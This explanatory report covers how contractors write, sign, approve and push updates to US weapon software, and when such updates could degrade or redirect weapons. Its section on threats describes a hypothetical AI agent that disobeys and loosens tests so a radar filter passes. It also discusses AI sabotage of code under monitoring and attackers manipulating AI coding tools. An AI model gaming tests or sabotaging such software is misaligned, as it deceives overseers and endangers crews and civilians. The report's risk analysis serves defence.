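# Contractor control of software and remote updates in weapons

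## What software a weapon needs after delivery, and who supplies it

Modern military aircraft, ships, vehicles and missiles run on software that keeps changing for as long as they stay in service. Private companies write much of this software, run some of it on their own computers and issue new versions for decades after they deliver the hardware. A *contractor* is a private company that builds, maintains or updates a weapon under a government contract. *Sustainment* is everything that keeps a weapon usable after delivery, including maintenance, spare parts, software and data.

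In an ordinary update, a fighter squadron receives a new software release from the aircraft's manufacturer. The responsible office has approved it, the maintainers load it according to procedure, and the aircraft fly the next morning. Nobody in the chain of command, from the maintainer to the general responsible for the fleet, knows everything that the release changed. This usually does no harm, but the aircraft are armed. Could the contractor's software process degrade or redirect weapons in the field without any military decision if an intruder got into it, if it was faulty, or if AI ran most of it? The answer depends on which software is involved, who writes it, and what "without any military decision" means.

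### Four kinds of software and data

A single weapon can contain hundreds or even thousands of separate software systems, according to *Weapon System Sustainment* (2019), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for the US Congress. The Pentagon expected to spend at least $15 billion over five years on sustaining such software. Lee Levy, when he commanded the Air Force Sustainment Center, described many weapons as "software packages that come in a really nice, winged wrapper". The Mitchell Institute (2021), an air-power think tank, quoted him to argue that the Pentagon's buying habits had not caught up with this.

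The Pentagon counts almost any change to software as sustainment, whether it corrects an error, adds a capability, adapts the software to new equipment or prevents a future problem. One change can do all of these. In GAO's example, an Army command was modifying its software to work with Windows 10, and the same work fixed old errors and added new functions. So a release that looks like a bug fix may well add new behaviour.

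*Flight and mission software* runs on the weapon itself and controls flight, sensors, displays and weapons. Lockheed Martin, the lead contractor for the F-35 fighter, develops that aircraft's software. On many older aircraft, government engineers do a large part of the work. The National Academies' *Air Force Software Sustainment and Maintenance of Weapons Systems* (2020) describes three Air Force software engineering groups with about 5,000 people, which performed or oversaw the work on almost 300 programs, including the B-1 bomber and the F-16 fighter. Contractors did roughly half of all Air Force software sustainment, but this is an estimate because Air Force staff could not measure the contractors' share.

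The Air Force's vice chief of staff, John Lamontagne, said in June 2026 that older aircraft can go 18 months between software updates (*Air Force Eyes Faster Software Updates for More Aircraft*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). The F-35 program planned a release every six months and then, from December 2021, every twelve, according to the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E, 2024). Lamontagne wants to separate the software that keeps an aircraft safely in the air from the software that runs its mission systems. The Air Force could then update a radar, for example, without taking the aircraft out of service, and contractors could issue updates without revalidating the entire system. Updates would be smaller and more frequent, and each would get a narrower check.

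A *mission data file* is separate from the program. An aircraft uses it to recognise and respond to radars and other threats, and to distinguish friendly signals from enemy ones. The US military writes most of these files itself. A squadron at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, with Air Force, Navy, Marine Corps, civilian and contractor staff, leads the laboratory that produces the files for American F-35s. After aircraft land, engineers search their sensor recordings for signals that have changed, and if a change is significant they rework the file and send it back out, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35*. Government engineers also helped produce the file that an F-16 received in flight during a demonstration, which Air Force Reserve Command described as a first.

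Contractors have a supporting role in this work. For instance, Aviation Today (2023) reported that BAE Systems won a contract worth up to $4.5 million to help test the F-35 files. But the files work only through the mission software that reads them, and on the F-35 that software is the contractor's.

Mission data used to change once or twice a year. The wing commander at Eglin, Larry Fenner, would not give the current pace but said it could never be fast enough. In *Rapid Electronic Warfare Update System Set For F-35 Test*, Trimble described a system that could deliver an update within hours of detecting a new radar signal, rather than days or weeks.

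Logistics and maintenance systems stay on the ground. The F-35 has ALIS, its original logistics information system, and ODIN, the planned cloud-based replacement. Contractors typically write such software and may own some of the machines it runs on. DOT&E describes ALIS as a network with equipment at squadron, national and program-wide level, some of it owned by the government and some by the contractor. A squadron's servers process data from the aircraft to identify faults and track how much life remains in critical parts. They also use records of dents and repairs to calculate how well the aircraft can still avoid radar detection. Every flight and repair changes the data, even when there is no new release of the programs. An aircraft with nothing mechanically wrong can be grounded because its records are missing or wrong.

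A weapon also needs ground tools that connect to it for maintenance and to load software and data. F-35 maintainers plug ruggedised laptops into the jet on the flight line to read fuel and oil levels, among other things, and to control some aircraft functions during maintenance. Shephard Media's *Australian, UK F-35 Reprogramming Lab opens* reported that Australian and British F-35s get their mission data before flight from a portable hard drive. The manufacturer usually supplies such tools, but newer firms now do too. Defense Unicorns, a startup, says its Android tablet application can load new software onto a squadron or more of aircraft. In March 2026 it used its tools to update an F-22 fighter, which it says took minutes. The tools' own software probably changes whenever the aircraft or the logistics system changes, since it has to stay compatible with both.

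### Why contractors stay for decades

A mechanic can repair a tank by replacing a broken track, but to repair software somebody has to write new code, test it and install it. That work requires the source code (the version that programmers can read and edit), a laboratory that reproduces the weapon's electronics, and engineers who know the design. After delivery the contractor often has all of these and the government may have only some.

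Anyone maintaining a weapon's software after delivery first needs the code. The Pentagon often negotiates a licence to use a contractor's software and leaves ownership with the company. What the licence permits depends on *data rights*, the government's legal permission to use, change or share what the contractor made. Having the code may not be enough. The National Academies found a few cases in which contractors had handed over source code without the accompanying design tools, which severely limited what government engineers could do.

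The laboratories used to test weapon software are expensive, and they have to match each version of the hardware in service. Flight-control and radar software depends so closely on the electronics it runs on that a programmer can't test it properly on an ordinary computer. If the contractor built the only suitable laboratory, and its contract never required it to deliver one, the software work tends to stay with the contractor.

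The people who maintain a weapon's software are the hardest part of its support to replace. Air Force groups have had to maintain programs in Ada and Jovial, languages that few young engineers want to learn, while competing with local technology firms that offered better pay. Navy officials told GAO that the Navy lacked the workforce to bring much more software work into its own depots, and that doing so could disrupt current programs.

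GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025) explains that the Pentagon often preferred in the past to let contractors support their own products. Under that approach, it needed to buy only a limited amount of *technical data*, meaning the drawings, manuals, specifications and software documentation needed to repair or change a system. Such choices last a long time. The Pentagon expects to operate the F-35 until 2088, according to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026), so engineers in the 2080s will probably maintain code whose ownership terms were settled before 2010.

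The government can sometimes replace the contractor. In 2013 the company that maintained a radar on the F-15 fighter shifted its focus to newer models and asked for more money to support the old one than the Air Force had budgeted. A government software group took over the work with no transition period, fixed existing defects in the code, and added new capabilities. Government engineers have also reverse-engineered software that came without documentation. The government depends most on the contractor where the contractor has all of the code, the laboratory and the people, and where the government has never practised doing the work without the contractor.

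### Who acts for the government

"The military" is several organisations here, and they see different parts of an update.

The *program office* manages the weapon as a product. It negotiates the contracts, directs the work and oversees what the contractor delivers. The F-35 Joint Program Office does this for the US Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps, seven partner countries and other foreign buyers. Its prime contractors are Lockheed Martin for the aircraft and Pratt & Whitney for the engine. A program office needs software engineers to know what a release contains, and the National Academies found them scarce in Air Force program offices. Some key posts were empty. Staff who worked on the F-22's software said that its program office had nobody they could discuss software with. Those interviews date from around 2020 and cover only one service, so other offices may well be better staffed.

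The *service*, meaning the Air Force, Navy, Marine Corps or Army, owns and pays for the weapons, sets priorities for new capabilities and helps decide whether a release goes to its units. The *test office*, DOT&E, is outside both the program office and the services' commands. It approves plans for *operational tests*, which are trials that military users carry out, independently of the developer, in conditions close to combat, and it reports on the results. A team made up entirely of US service personnel, not DOT&E, flies the F-35 in these tests.

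The *unit*, the squadron or ship's crew that installs the release and relies on it, comes last. It generally knows the least about the code, though it knows the most about how the weapon behaves day to day. Its commander can report a fault or ground an aircraft, but has no practical way to inspect what the contractor sent.

### Degrade, redirect and military decision

*Degrading* a weapon means making it less available or less effective. *Redirecting* it means changing what it identifies, aims at or does, against its operators' intent. A mission data file that omits a new missile radar degrades the aircraft, because the pilot gets no warning. A file that labels a friendly radar as hostile redirects the aircraft, even if nobody has fired yet.

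Official policy contains similar ideas to both of these. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a directive on weapons that select targets or help to select them, defines a "failure" as an "actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality". Its list of possible causes includes coding errors and enemy infiltration of the industrial supply chain. The directive also defines an "unintended engagement", roughly the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. Redirection is broader, because it starts with the wrong identification, whether or not anyone fires. The directive doesn't cover systems that are not weapons, so it probably excludes a maintenance database, even one that many aircraft depend on.

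A *military decision* is an informed choice by a person with military authority to accept a particular change or effect. For example, the F-35 program planned to field a release called 30R05, but the program office and the services decided not to because significant faults remained unresolved and work on the next version was pressing. Fielding the release with the same knowledge of its faults would also have been a military decision, though perhaps a bad one.

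An effect can come about without such a decision in three quite different ways.

An *unapproved change* is one that nobody with authority accepted. A contractor might alter a logistics system on its own servers without telling the program office, or an intruder might replace a file after it was approved.

In an *uninformed approval*, somebody approved the release but could not have known what it would do. The squadron's update described at the start is an example if it contains a fault or hidden code that no test revealed. An official can give an informed approval without reading a million lines of code. If testers find that a release makes the radar lose targets in heavy rain, and an official fields it anyway because another fix is urgent, that official has made a military decision about the radar, while a colleague who signs the same release without the test result has not. A general may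 have accepted earlier, as a matter of policy, that contractors' software will sometimes have faults. That may settle who is to blame for a particular fault, but it doesn't show that anybody chose it.

In an *overridden instruction*, a commander or operator gives an order and the software does something else. For example, a unit postpones an update and the system installs it anyway, or a pilot selects one target and the aircraft tracks another. Some overrides are intended, such as the F-35's automatic system that takes control to stop a pilot from flying into the ground. The program added it because the services made it a priority. An override happens without a military decision only when nobody with authority had accepted that the software could act that way.

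## How an update travels from the contractor to the weapon

Suppose a destroyer's radar software keeps discarding small, slow drones because it misclassifies them as birds. The crew reports the problem, and the contractor has to change the filter. The change may be only a few dozen lines of code, but people in several companies and offices have to write, build, test, sign, approve, send and install it before it takes effect on the ship. This sequence is the *update pipeline*. At almost every step someone can stop the change, usually a different person each time, and most of these people see only their own part of the pipeline.

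The radar fix is made up, but the Navy has described real pipelines that it could go through. For decades, Navy engineers carried boxes of CDs or tapes to wherever a ship was in port, then spent weeks aboard loading and checking the software. A Navy centre has replaced this method for some programs. Johnson, George and Jenkins, who work there, explain the new method in *Overmatch Software Armory* (2024). The Armory is a *software factory*, a shared set of computers, tools and rules for building, testing and releasing programs. It handles command-and-control software, which commanders use to follow events and direct their forces. A separate Navy factory in Maryland, the Forge, works on combat systems. The main combat system is Aegis, which connects radar, displays and missiles on much of the surface fleet.

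### Writing, building and testing the change

The program office first decides whether to pay for the radar fix and how urgent it is. If it agrees to pay, the contractor's programmers write the code. Usually no service member reads it, though government engineers can if the contract gives them the source code. The Navy centre began pushing for that access in 2006, after recurring faults in command software that its engineers couldn't trace without seeing the code. Companies often resisted. Once contracts required companies to deliver the code to a government repository, engineers diagnosed long-standing faults faster, according to Johnson and colleagues.

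Building turns the source code into the program that the ship's computers run, and it usually pulls in ready-made components from other firms. Anyone who controls the build computer can insert something that appears nowhere in the contractor's source code, so it matters who owns that computer. A contractor on the Armory may start work on its own machines but must later move the code into the Navy's factory and compile it there. Lockheed Martin has done something similar with Aegis. In an announcement carried by I-Connect007, it described a recent package as the first it compiled from the Forge's environment. This should let the government inspect the build, but the Forge's staff include people from Lockheed Martin and other companies, according to Kubitza (2021) in *PTDO Under SECNAV Meets with FORGE Leadership*, a Navy news story.

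The contractor tests the change first. Its engineers might run recorded radar data through the new filter and check that it keeps the drone and still discards the gull. If they misunderstood the problem when they wrote the code, they will probably make the same mistake in the tests.

Government engineers then check the software against its specification (developmental testing, in Pentagon terms), and military users may try it in an operational test. The Department of Defense's *Software DT&E in DevSecOps Guidebook* (2025) says testers should join early, when the team decides what the smallest useful release must do and which tests it must pass before units use it. ("DevSecOps" means that developers, security staff and operators share one largely automated pipeline.) The contractor, the government testers and the operational testers should all see the same test data. For the radar fix, a tester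 who has been to sea might ask for recordings from rough weather, which the contractor hadn't thought to use.

A program has to pass eight "gate tests" before the Armory releases it. Some of these scan the source code for known kinds of error, probe the running program for weaknesses, list its components and search for classified words. Developers have 21 days to deal with whatever the tests find, and the remaining risk can't be above low to moderate. The tests mostly check security. A filter that mistakes a real missile for a bird and discards it could pass every vulnerability scan, because that fault doesn't make the code insecure. Finding it takes realistic radar data and somebody who knows what a missile looks like in that data.

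At the Forge, cybersecurity, safety and testing officials must each approve an update, and any of them can refuse. Forge staff told Breaking Defense that the process used to be slow mainly because these officials lacked current information. The team now puts its test evidence in a shared "data lake", where the officials can follow the work as it happens. When a commodore wanted changes to a touch-screen map on the cruiser USS Monterey, the team delivered them in four weeks instead of the years the usual process could have taken. Seeing the work early makes it easier for officials to object, because the contractor hasn't finished yet. But they also rely on evidence that the developers' own tools probably produced.

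### What a signature proves

Once the radar fix has passed its tests, somebody signs the file. *Code signing* adds a cryptographic mark that lets a machine check who issued a file and whether anyone has altered it since. The signer's computer reduces the file to a short fingerprint, called a hash, which changes completely if even one character of the file changes. It then combines the hash with a secret number, the private key, to produce the signature. The ship's computer holds the matching public key. It recalculates the hash and uses the key to check that the signature fits. If somebody changed the file on the way, or signed it with another key, the check fails and the computer should refuse the file.

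Encryption Consulting, a security company, describes the purpose of signing as proving that software is authentic and unmodified. A valid signature shows only that someone with the private key signed this exact file. It doesn't show that the filter works, that anybody tested it, or that the build computer was uncompromised. In the SolarWinds compromise, attackers got their code into a product before the company signed it, so customers' computers accepted it as genuine. An attacker who steals the key can sign anything. Old releases also keep their valid signatures after their vulnerabilities become known, so the ship needs a separate rule to stop somebody from reinstalling them.

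The ship checks an update's signature without the crew's involvement. The value of that check depends on who holds the private key. If the contractor signs at the end of its own build, the signature covers the contractor's process but nothing that happened afterwards. If a government office signs only after its own tests, it can refuse to sign, and the ship can reject any file the office hasn't released, even one from the contractor's real servers.

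Signatures also depend on mathematics that makes it practically impossible to work out the private key from the public one. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had discovered, while testing AI models it hasn't released, that some of the cryptography used on the internet is weaker than experts had believed. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they existed long before anyone noticed them. Anthropic (2026) said that they pose no immediate threat to the public. The flaws don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are algorithms designed to resist future quantum computers. The companies told the government first and are withholding their methods. They named no algorithm, so outsiders can't tell whether the findings concern signatures or whether any weapon's updates rely on the affected mathematics.

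Three days earlier the National Security Agency (NSA), which sets cryptographic rules for US military and intelligence systems, had told the owners and suppliers of those systems to move to the post-quantum standards faster. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that they should list where they use public-key algorithms and decide what to do about equipment they can't patch. From 1 January 2027 new national security purchases must use quantum-resistant algorithms. The NSA and two other US offices said the recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography now in use.

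The NSA also warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). Weapons seem likely to have this problem because they serve for decades, and the part that checks signatures often sits in low-level firmware or a chip, where it is hard to replace.

The NSA (2024) addresses its rules to the owners and vendors of national security systems, which under federal law include equipment that is an integral part of a weapon. Software signing had the earliest deadline in the NSA's plan. Quantum-resistant signatures were to be preferred by 2025 and mandatory by 2030, according to Encryption Consulting's *Preparing for CNSA 2.0*. Vendors can use LMS or XMSS, which build signatures out of hashes, or ML-DSA, which relies on lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions).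 Preuß Mattsson's *New FAQ for CNSA 2.0* quotes an NSA notice confirming that vendors can sign software with ML-DSA.

The choice of signature method may matter over a weapon's lifetime. Otto reports that research Anthropic published the same week weakened the mathematics behind ML-DSA, without a practical break, and that Anthropic had become "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run. Anthropic says this research is unrelated to the weaknesses it announced on 5 December. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had already reported a weakness in HAWK, another signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers, though this affected no system in use. A program office choosing a method for a weapon that will serve for forty years has some reason to prefer hash-based signatures, and a stronger reason to make sure it can change the method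 later.

### Security approval, release by release or in advance

A signed release still needs permission to run on a military network. Traditionally an *authorising official*, who answers for the security of a group of systems, reviews the evidence and grants an "authority to operate", accepting the security risk of one system at one moment. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that officials usually grant this authority for one to three years and review the system again when it expires. Significant changes before then are supposed to go back to the official, but the rules don't define "significant" precisely. The manager of the radar program could call the fix minor and install it, or could hold it for months until the official's staff have time to review it.

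Under *continuous authorisation*, the Pentagon approves a particular way of making software in advance, and releases made that way can go out without a new security authorisation each time. The older rules require approval of the system as it stands. The Air Force software unit Kessel Run began using continuous authorisation in 2018. The Department of Defense memo *Continuous Authorization To Operate (cATO)* (2022) set conditions for the whole department. Officials must be able to see the state of the system's security controls at all times, defenders must be able to respond to attacks in real time or close to it, and the software must come through an approved type of pipeline. The authorising official and the service's chief information security officer make the case for approval, and the Pentagon's chief information security officer decides. The approval has no expiry date, but the Pentagon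 can revoke it after an incident or if monitoring shows poor security. The system then falls back on its ordinary authorisation.

The Department of Defense's *DevSecOps Continuous Authority to Operate Evaluation Criteria* sets out what assessors look for in the factory's technology, procedures and people. Outside specialists must try to break into the development and operational environments every year. The factory must show what makes each automated gate close, divide duties among its staff and watch for insiders who might do harm.

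The department gives the Forge as an example of a factory, and a weapon system as an example of where such software may go. Each Navy ship that takes the Forge's software has its own authority to operate, so the approval of the factory doesn't cover the ship. The factory and the ship need an agreement before software can pass from one to the other, and the ship's authorising official could presumably refuse to agree. Once the agreement exists, the department wants the software to pass "seamlessly".

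Under the older rules, an official could at least review the radar fix, even if only on paper. With continuous authorisation, the official may have approved the factory a year before anybody wrote the fix. That approval is an informed decision about the factory but not the filter, and it doesn't count as a military decision to accept what the filter does. An intruder working inside the factory would benefit from its approval until the monitoring caught something. Security approval deals only with the risk of attack, so testers and safety officials still have to decide whether the radar works, and the service whether it wants the release.

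### Sending, installing and going back

An *over-the-air update* reaches a weapon over a network or radio link instead of on a disc or drive. In the Armory, sailors aboard ship download finished programs from something like an app store. Bandwidth at sea is scarce, so developers divide large programs into *containers*, small packages that each hold a piece of software and what it needs to run. The first operational install, in January 2023, took 72 hours even though the ship was tied up in San Diego with engineers aboard, and some of the larger containers timed out. After the engineers changed the container sizes and queue settings, later transfers took a few hours.

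Steve Murphy, the Forge's engineering manager, told Breaking Defense that ships should be able to receive software and then choose whether to use it, as people do with their phones. This would let the captain refuse an update. The captain can judge whether this is a bad week to restart the radar, but has no way to judge the filter. *Anticipating the Future Fight*, a Navy article (Chen, 2026), describes updates from Project Overmatch, the Navy effort that took over the Armory, as "continuously pushed out to users", which leaves it unclear how far a crew can decline them.

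Johnson and colleagues report that sailors have been reluctant to install software without an engineer standing by, because an update that shut down and restarted the ship's main network at the wrong moment could be catastrophic. Engineers therefore still helped with installs, though this took them two or three days instead of the earlier two weeks. Johnson and colleagues treat the reluctance as a lack of trust that the Navy has to overcome. They may well be right about most updates, but a sailor who hesitates is also the last person who can stop a bad one from being installed.

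If the radar starts to miss aircraft after the update, the ship can return to an earlier build, which the Armory keeps for this purpose. This works if the old version is still compatible with everything that has changed since, and if the crew has time. Somebody also has to notice the fault and connect it to the update. A filter that drops one contact in a thousand is harder to notice than a crash, and restoring the old version doesn't recover the contacts the ship has already missed.

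### Demonstrations and routine practice

Most of the over-the-air updates that the US military has publicly described were either trials on combat equipment or fairly routine deliveries of software that doesn't itself aim or fire weapons.

In a 2021 test, engineers at a software laboratory sent a new mission data file by satellite to an F-16 hundreds of miles away, flying from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. Software on a cockpit display processed the file and loaded it into the computer that manages the aircraft's countermeasures. The pilot could then identify a previously unknown threat signal. Air Force Reserve Command's *F-16 receives in-flight software update during recent flight test* calls this a proof of concept. The test needed no new hardware on the aircraft, so the route for sending updates in flight already existed. Government engineers did most of the work, so the test showed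 little about what a contractor could send.

That same year, USS Monterey became the first Navy ship to receive weapons-system software updates at sea, while deployed to the Middle East. According to Kubitza, The Forge sent two updates to a prototype system on the ship. They improved its displays, planning tools and cybersecurity. As Kubitza describes them, neither changed how the ship guided its missiles.

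The Navy then tried this on a destroyer's main combat system. By December 2023, USS Winston Churchill had spent six months with a version of Aegis that runs on ordinary servers instead of the special hardware older versions need. Rear Admiral Seiko Okano, who was in charge of the Navy's combat systems, told Defense News that a software upgrade normally took a ship out of action for weeks. The Navy had done one on the Churchill in days, and had also sent the ship an update over the air. The ship was still going through qualification trials at the time.

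In March 2026, the startup Defense Unicorns and an Air Force software directorate demonstrated fast software installation on an F-22. They put new software into a part of the aircraft's computing that accepts programs from different suppliers, according to Defence Blog's *U.S. Air Force tests rapid F-22 software update system*. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that anyone sent the software to the aircraft by radio. Defense Unicorns' chief executive, Rob Slaughter, said that adding new software to a fighter used to take months of integration work and depend on the original manufacturer. Tools like this reduce that dependence, but they also add a supplier whose own software has to be trustworthy.

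Routine over-the-air updates have mostly gone to command-and-control software on ships. The Navy counted more than 70 installs in 2023, but that figure counts individual programs, both new ones and updates, and some of the sites that receive them are ashore. By January 2026, more than 80 ships were deploying with Overmatch software, according to Chen. These programs don't fire weapons, but commanders use what they see on such systems to help decide where to send ships and what to treat as hostile.

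In 2026 two Navy Department leaders, James Day and Justin Fanelli, wrote that the service was extending over-the-air updates from email and other office networks to "combat systems, like radar, sonar, and weapons". If so, the radar fix is now plausible. In their Breaking Defense article, *Updating Navy warships at the speed of software*, they argue for a policy they are responsible for, and they don't say how many ships are involved or describe a particular update. Lockheed Martin has announced a six-month cycle of Aegis updates and certifications for the fleet. Ships could receive those releases over the air or in port.

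Makers may end up changing the software on drones more often than on anything else. The design of the Air Force's planned drone wingmen, which will fly alongside fighters, allows frequent updates, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. *Mission Systems ASE Architecture Review Board*, a set of Air Force slides by Liu and Noble (2026), lists two tests of switching software. Anduril's YFQ-44 drone switched between autonomy programs from Anduril and Shield AI, and Northrop Grumman's Talon IQ test aircraft swapped autonomy functions in flight. The programs were probably on board already, so switching them isn't the same as taking a new release from the maker's servers, and neither test shows a maker routinely updating drones in service. Liu and Noble also plan laboratory demonstrations of in-flight updates to parts of a munition's software, so a missile's software might change after launch.

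### Keeping flight safety apart from mission software

A fault in flight-control software can kill a crew within seconds, so after a change that might affect it, engineers have to show again that the aircraft is *airworthy*, meaning safe to fly. If the radar program shares a computer and memory with the flight controls, even a small change to the radar program can require a new airworthiness review. Designers can avoid this by giving mission programs their own computers, or an isolated part of a shared one, and allowing only certain kinds of message to pass between those programs and the flight controls. The aircraft then keeps flying normally if the radar program crashes. Liu and Noble promise "no airworthiness impacts for updates" on this basis.

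This separation protects the crew from a crash, but it does much less to protect anyone the aircraft might shoot at. The programs that find, identify and aim at targets are all on the mission side, together with the jammers and missile warnings. A bad update there could leave the aircraft flying perfectly but giving no warning of an incoming missile, or make it track a friendly helicopter as hostile. The separation therefore prevents some ways of degrading a weapon but hardly any ways of redirecting it. Because nobody has to repeat the airworthiness check, an update that changes what the aircraft identifies as hostile could get less scrutiny than before, unless somebody replaces that check with a separate test of targeting.

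On a drone the boundary is weaker still, because the mission software also chooses where to fly. The flight side can reject a turn that would tear off a wing, but it has no basis for rejecting one that is safe to fly and leads towards the wrong town. Liu and Noble seem to allow for some of this, since they promise only "reduced" airworthiness effects for autonomy software.

The separation between programs also has to be reliable. Air Force planners are working with the F-35 program office and Lockheed Martin on a separate area for mission software inside the aircraft's existing core processor. If the plan goes ahead, programs from new suppliers would share hardware with the software that runs there now. Whether a fault or an intruder could cross from one to the other would depend on how well the engineers divided the processor. A narrow check after each update makes sense only if somebody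 has tested that division thoroughly and tests it again whenever it changes.

### How fast updates should go

The argument for fast updates comes mostly from recent wars. Day and Fanelli point to Ukraine and the Red Sea, where each side finds and jams the other's sensors and radio links, and an advantage can disappear in weeks, days or hours. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told Air & Space Forces Magazine that GPS jamming around the Persian Gulf has forced the military to reprogram aircraft to cope with false or missing positions. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed software had caused some civilian deaths while fixes for known problems waited for security approval. The officer doesn't identify the incident, so it is hard to know what faster approval would have changed. But delay plainly harms people too, and a security hole stays open while its patch waits.

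But a hurried fix can be worse than the original fault, and a common pipeline can deliver it to dozens of ships at once. Independent testers have found serious defects in F-35 software releases, for instance. Commander Rebecca Adams, who leads the fielding of Overmatch systems, acknowledges that crews get them without robust training and that the Navy has to accept "more risk than has been typical". Trying a release on one ship first would limit the damage but delay the update for the others by some days.

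Some of the waiting happens before the security assessment begins. Carroll found no reliable figures for how long approval takes, but people who have been through it describe spending months finding the right official and learning what that official wants. The Pentagon could cut that time without losing any scrutiny. The assessment itself may be worth less than it appears, since assessors rarely understand the software, the threats, the mission and the rules together. Congress has now set deadlines for these approvals and requires written reasons for delays. Carroll welcomes this because the old incentives pushed officials towards avoiding risk, but the change also makes it harder for an official with a vague but sound worry to hold up a release.

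How fast an update should move probably depends on what it changes. A mission data entry for a new enemy radar is small and may be useless in a month. A new radar filter affects everything the ship sees and may stay in place for years, so another week of testing does little harm unless the drones are already attacking. Carroll, who wants most approvals to go much faster, would let a security approval from one part of the military count automatically in the others, but she would exclude nuclear command systems, next-generation fighters and nuclear submarines.

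## The conditions under which an update could degrade or redirect a weapon

Suppose the destroyer's new radar filter correctly keeps the small drones but discards one type of anti-ship missile. This mistake causes harm only if seven things happen in sequence.

1. *A harmful change gets into the software.* Someone or something with access to the code, the build computer or a ready-made component has to make a mistake or act in bad faith.
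2. *The change passes the contractor's tests.* The tests must leave out the situation in which it does harm, or whoever made the change must be able to influence them.
3. *It passes the government's tests.* The government's testers must have the same gap, or must have relied on the contractor's results.
4. *An official approves the release.* The official must have no better evidence than the tests gave, or must have approved the software factory in advance. An official who knows about the flaw and accepts it has made a military decision.
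5. *The release reaches enough weapons to matter.* One ship may be enough if it is the only one protecting a convoy. One fighter out of several hundred usually isn't.
6. *The change takes effect.* A missile of that type has to come, and everything else that might detect it, from a second radar to a lookout, has to miss it too.
7. *Nobody notices and reverses the change in time.* The crew must be unable to tell that the radar is missing anything, or unable to restore the old version before the missile arrives.

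Some changes can skip steps in the update process. If an intruder swaps a file after approval, the new file isn't tested, though the ship's signature check should reject it. If a contractor changes a logistics program on a server that every squadron uses, it doesn't have to send the squadrons anything.

### Attackers, errors and AI systems

A harmful change can come from an outside attacker, an honest error or an AI system that acts against its instructions. In all three cases, the change gets approved and reaches weapons in much the same way, because officials see similar paperwork and the release goes to the same weapons. The other conditions for a harmful update differ depending on the source.

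| Link | Outside attacker | Honest error | AI system acting against its instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting in | Has to break into the contractor or one of its suppliers | Happens in any large project | Already has access if the contractor uses it to write code |
| Contractor's tests | Can shape the change to pass, after studying the tests | Passes if nobody thought of the situation | Can shape the change to pass, and may have written the tests |
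| Government's tests | Has to learn what a second organisation checks | Passes if the government tests the same situations | Has less influence, unless the government relies on the contractor's tests or the same AI model |
| Taking effect | Can choose the conditions in advance | Depends on chance | Could choose the conditions, if it knows enough about how the military uses the weapon |
| Discovery and repair | Hides, and may obstruct the repair | The contractor wants to find it | The contractor may ask the same AI system to look for the fault |

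Honest errors are common, but their effects on a weapon are accidental. An attacker can choose a particular effect but may work for a year to get a single change into the software. An AI system that already writes the contractor's code can insert changes more easily, so the risk from it depends mostly on how it behaves and what it is able to do.

An AI system can cause harm without having a hostile goal. Suppose a programmer tells an AI agent to make the filter pass 200 recorded test runs without touching the tests, but the agent disobeys and loosens three of the tests until the filter passes. The ship then gets a filter that may fail in three kinds of weather. Deliberate sabotage would take much more: a goal that conflicts with the operators' goals, an understanding of how the ship fights, and enough consistency to pursue that goal across many separate tasks while people and monitoring programs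 watch. Only experiments can show how often AI systems do either.

AI tools can now write nearly complete applications, generate tests and review code, according to the National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025). A model that does all three can repeat its own misunderstanding in the tests, just as the contractor's engineers can. *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction from the Department of War (the Trump administration's preferred name for the Department of Defense), has required software projects since September to record which models they used to generate or test software. A program office could use the record to check whether the same model wrote the code and the tests, but the instruction's rules on AI don't require a different model for each.

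The origins can also combine. For example, instead of changing the code directly, an attacker might manipulate the AI tool that a contractor's programmers use.

### Why it is easier to degrade a weapon than to redirect it

The simplest way for an update to degrade a weapon is to introduce errors into its maintenance records. Suppose a faulty release of logistics software lists a sound part as expired on every aircraft in a wing. Nothing aboard the aircraft changes, but maintainers following their rules ground the jets, and no pilot or sensor has a chance to reveal the error. A maintainer could inspect the part by hand, but may not have the authority to release the jet on that basis.

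For safety, engineers generally design weapons so that missing or contradictory data stops a flight or a launch. This is sensible, but it means a random fault can make a weapon unavailable in many ways and make it attack the wrong target in only a few.

To redirect a weapon, an update has to make the software produce wrong information that looks correct. If a fighter's mission data file labels a friendly air-defence radar as hostile, the pilot may still know that friendly forces hold the area, and controllers or other aircraft may have sensor data that contradicts the label. The pilot would also have to select the target, arm a weapon and release it. An attacker would need much more knowledge to cause this than to spoil a database, because they would have to understand how the sensors, the data file and the displays work together. They would probably also need a laboratory to rehearse in.

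These obstacles are weaker than they look when they rely on the same source. If the other aircraft in the formation carry the same data file, they will probably mislabel the radar in the same way. Pilots may also have only seconds to decide, and they have learned to trust a display that is nearly always right.

Degrading a weapon isn't always easier to hide than redirecting it. A commander knows about a grounded wing within hours, so the effect depends on how quickly somebody can correct the records. Two days on the ground may hardly matter in peacetime but could matter enormously in the first week of a war. But a fault that stops a missile-warning system from responding to one type of missile may go unnoticed until such a missile arrives.

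### Weapons without a crew

Some obstacles to redirecting a weapon disappear when nobody is aboard. A remote operator can still refuse to fire, but usually sees the scene through the drone's own sensors and software. If an update makes the drone label a bus as a missile launcher, the operator sees the same wrong label. Unprocessed video helps the operator catch the error if the radio link can carry it and the operator has time to look.

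How much the operator can catch also depends on whether the operator or the weapon selects the target. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense policy on autonomy in weapons, calls a weapon *semi-autonomous* if its designers intend it to attack only targets that an operator has selected, such as one tank or a particular formation of tanks. It calls a weapon *autonomous* if, once activated, the weapon can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) gives Russia's V2U drone as a reported example of a weapon that attacks with no operator involved.

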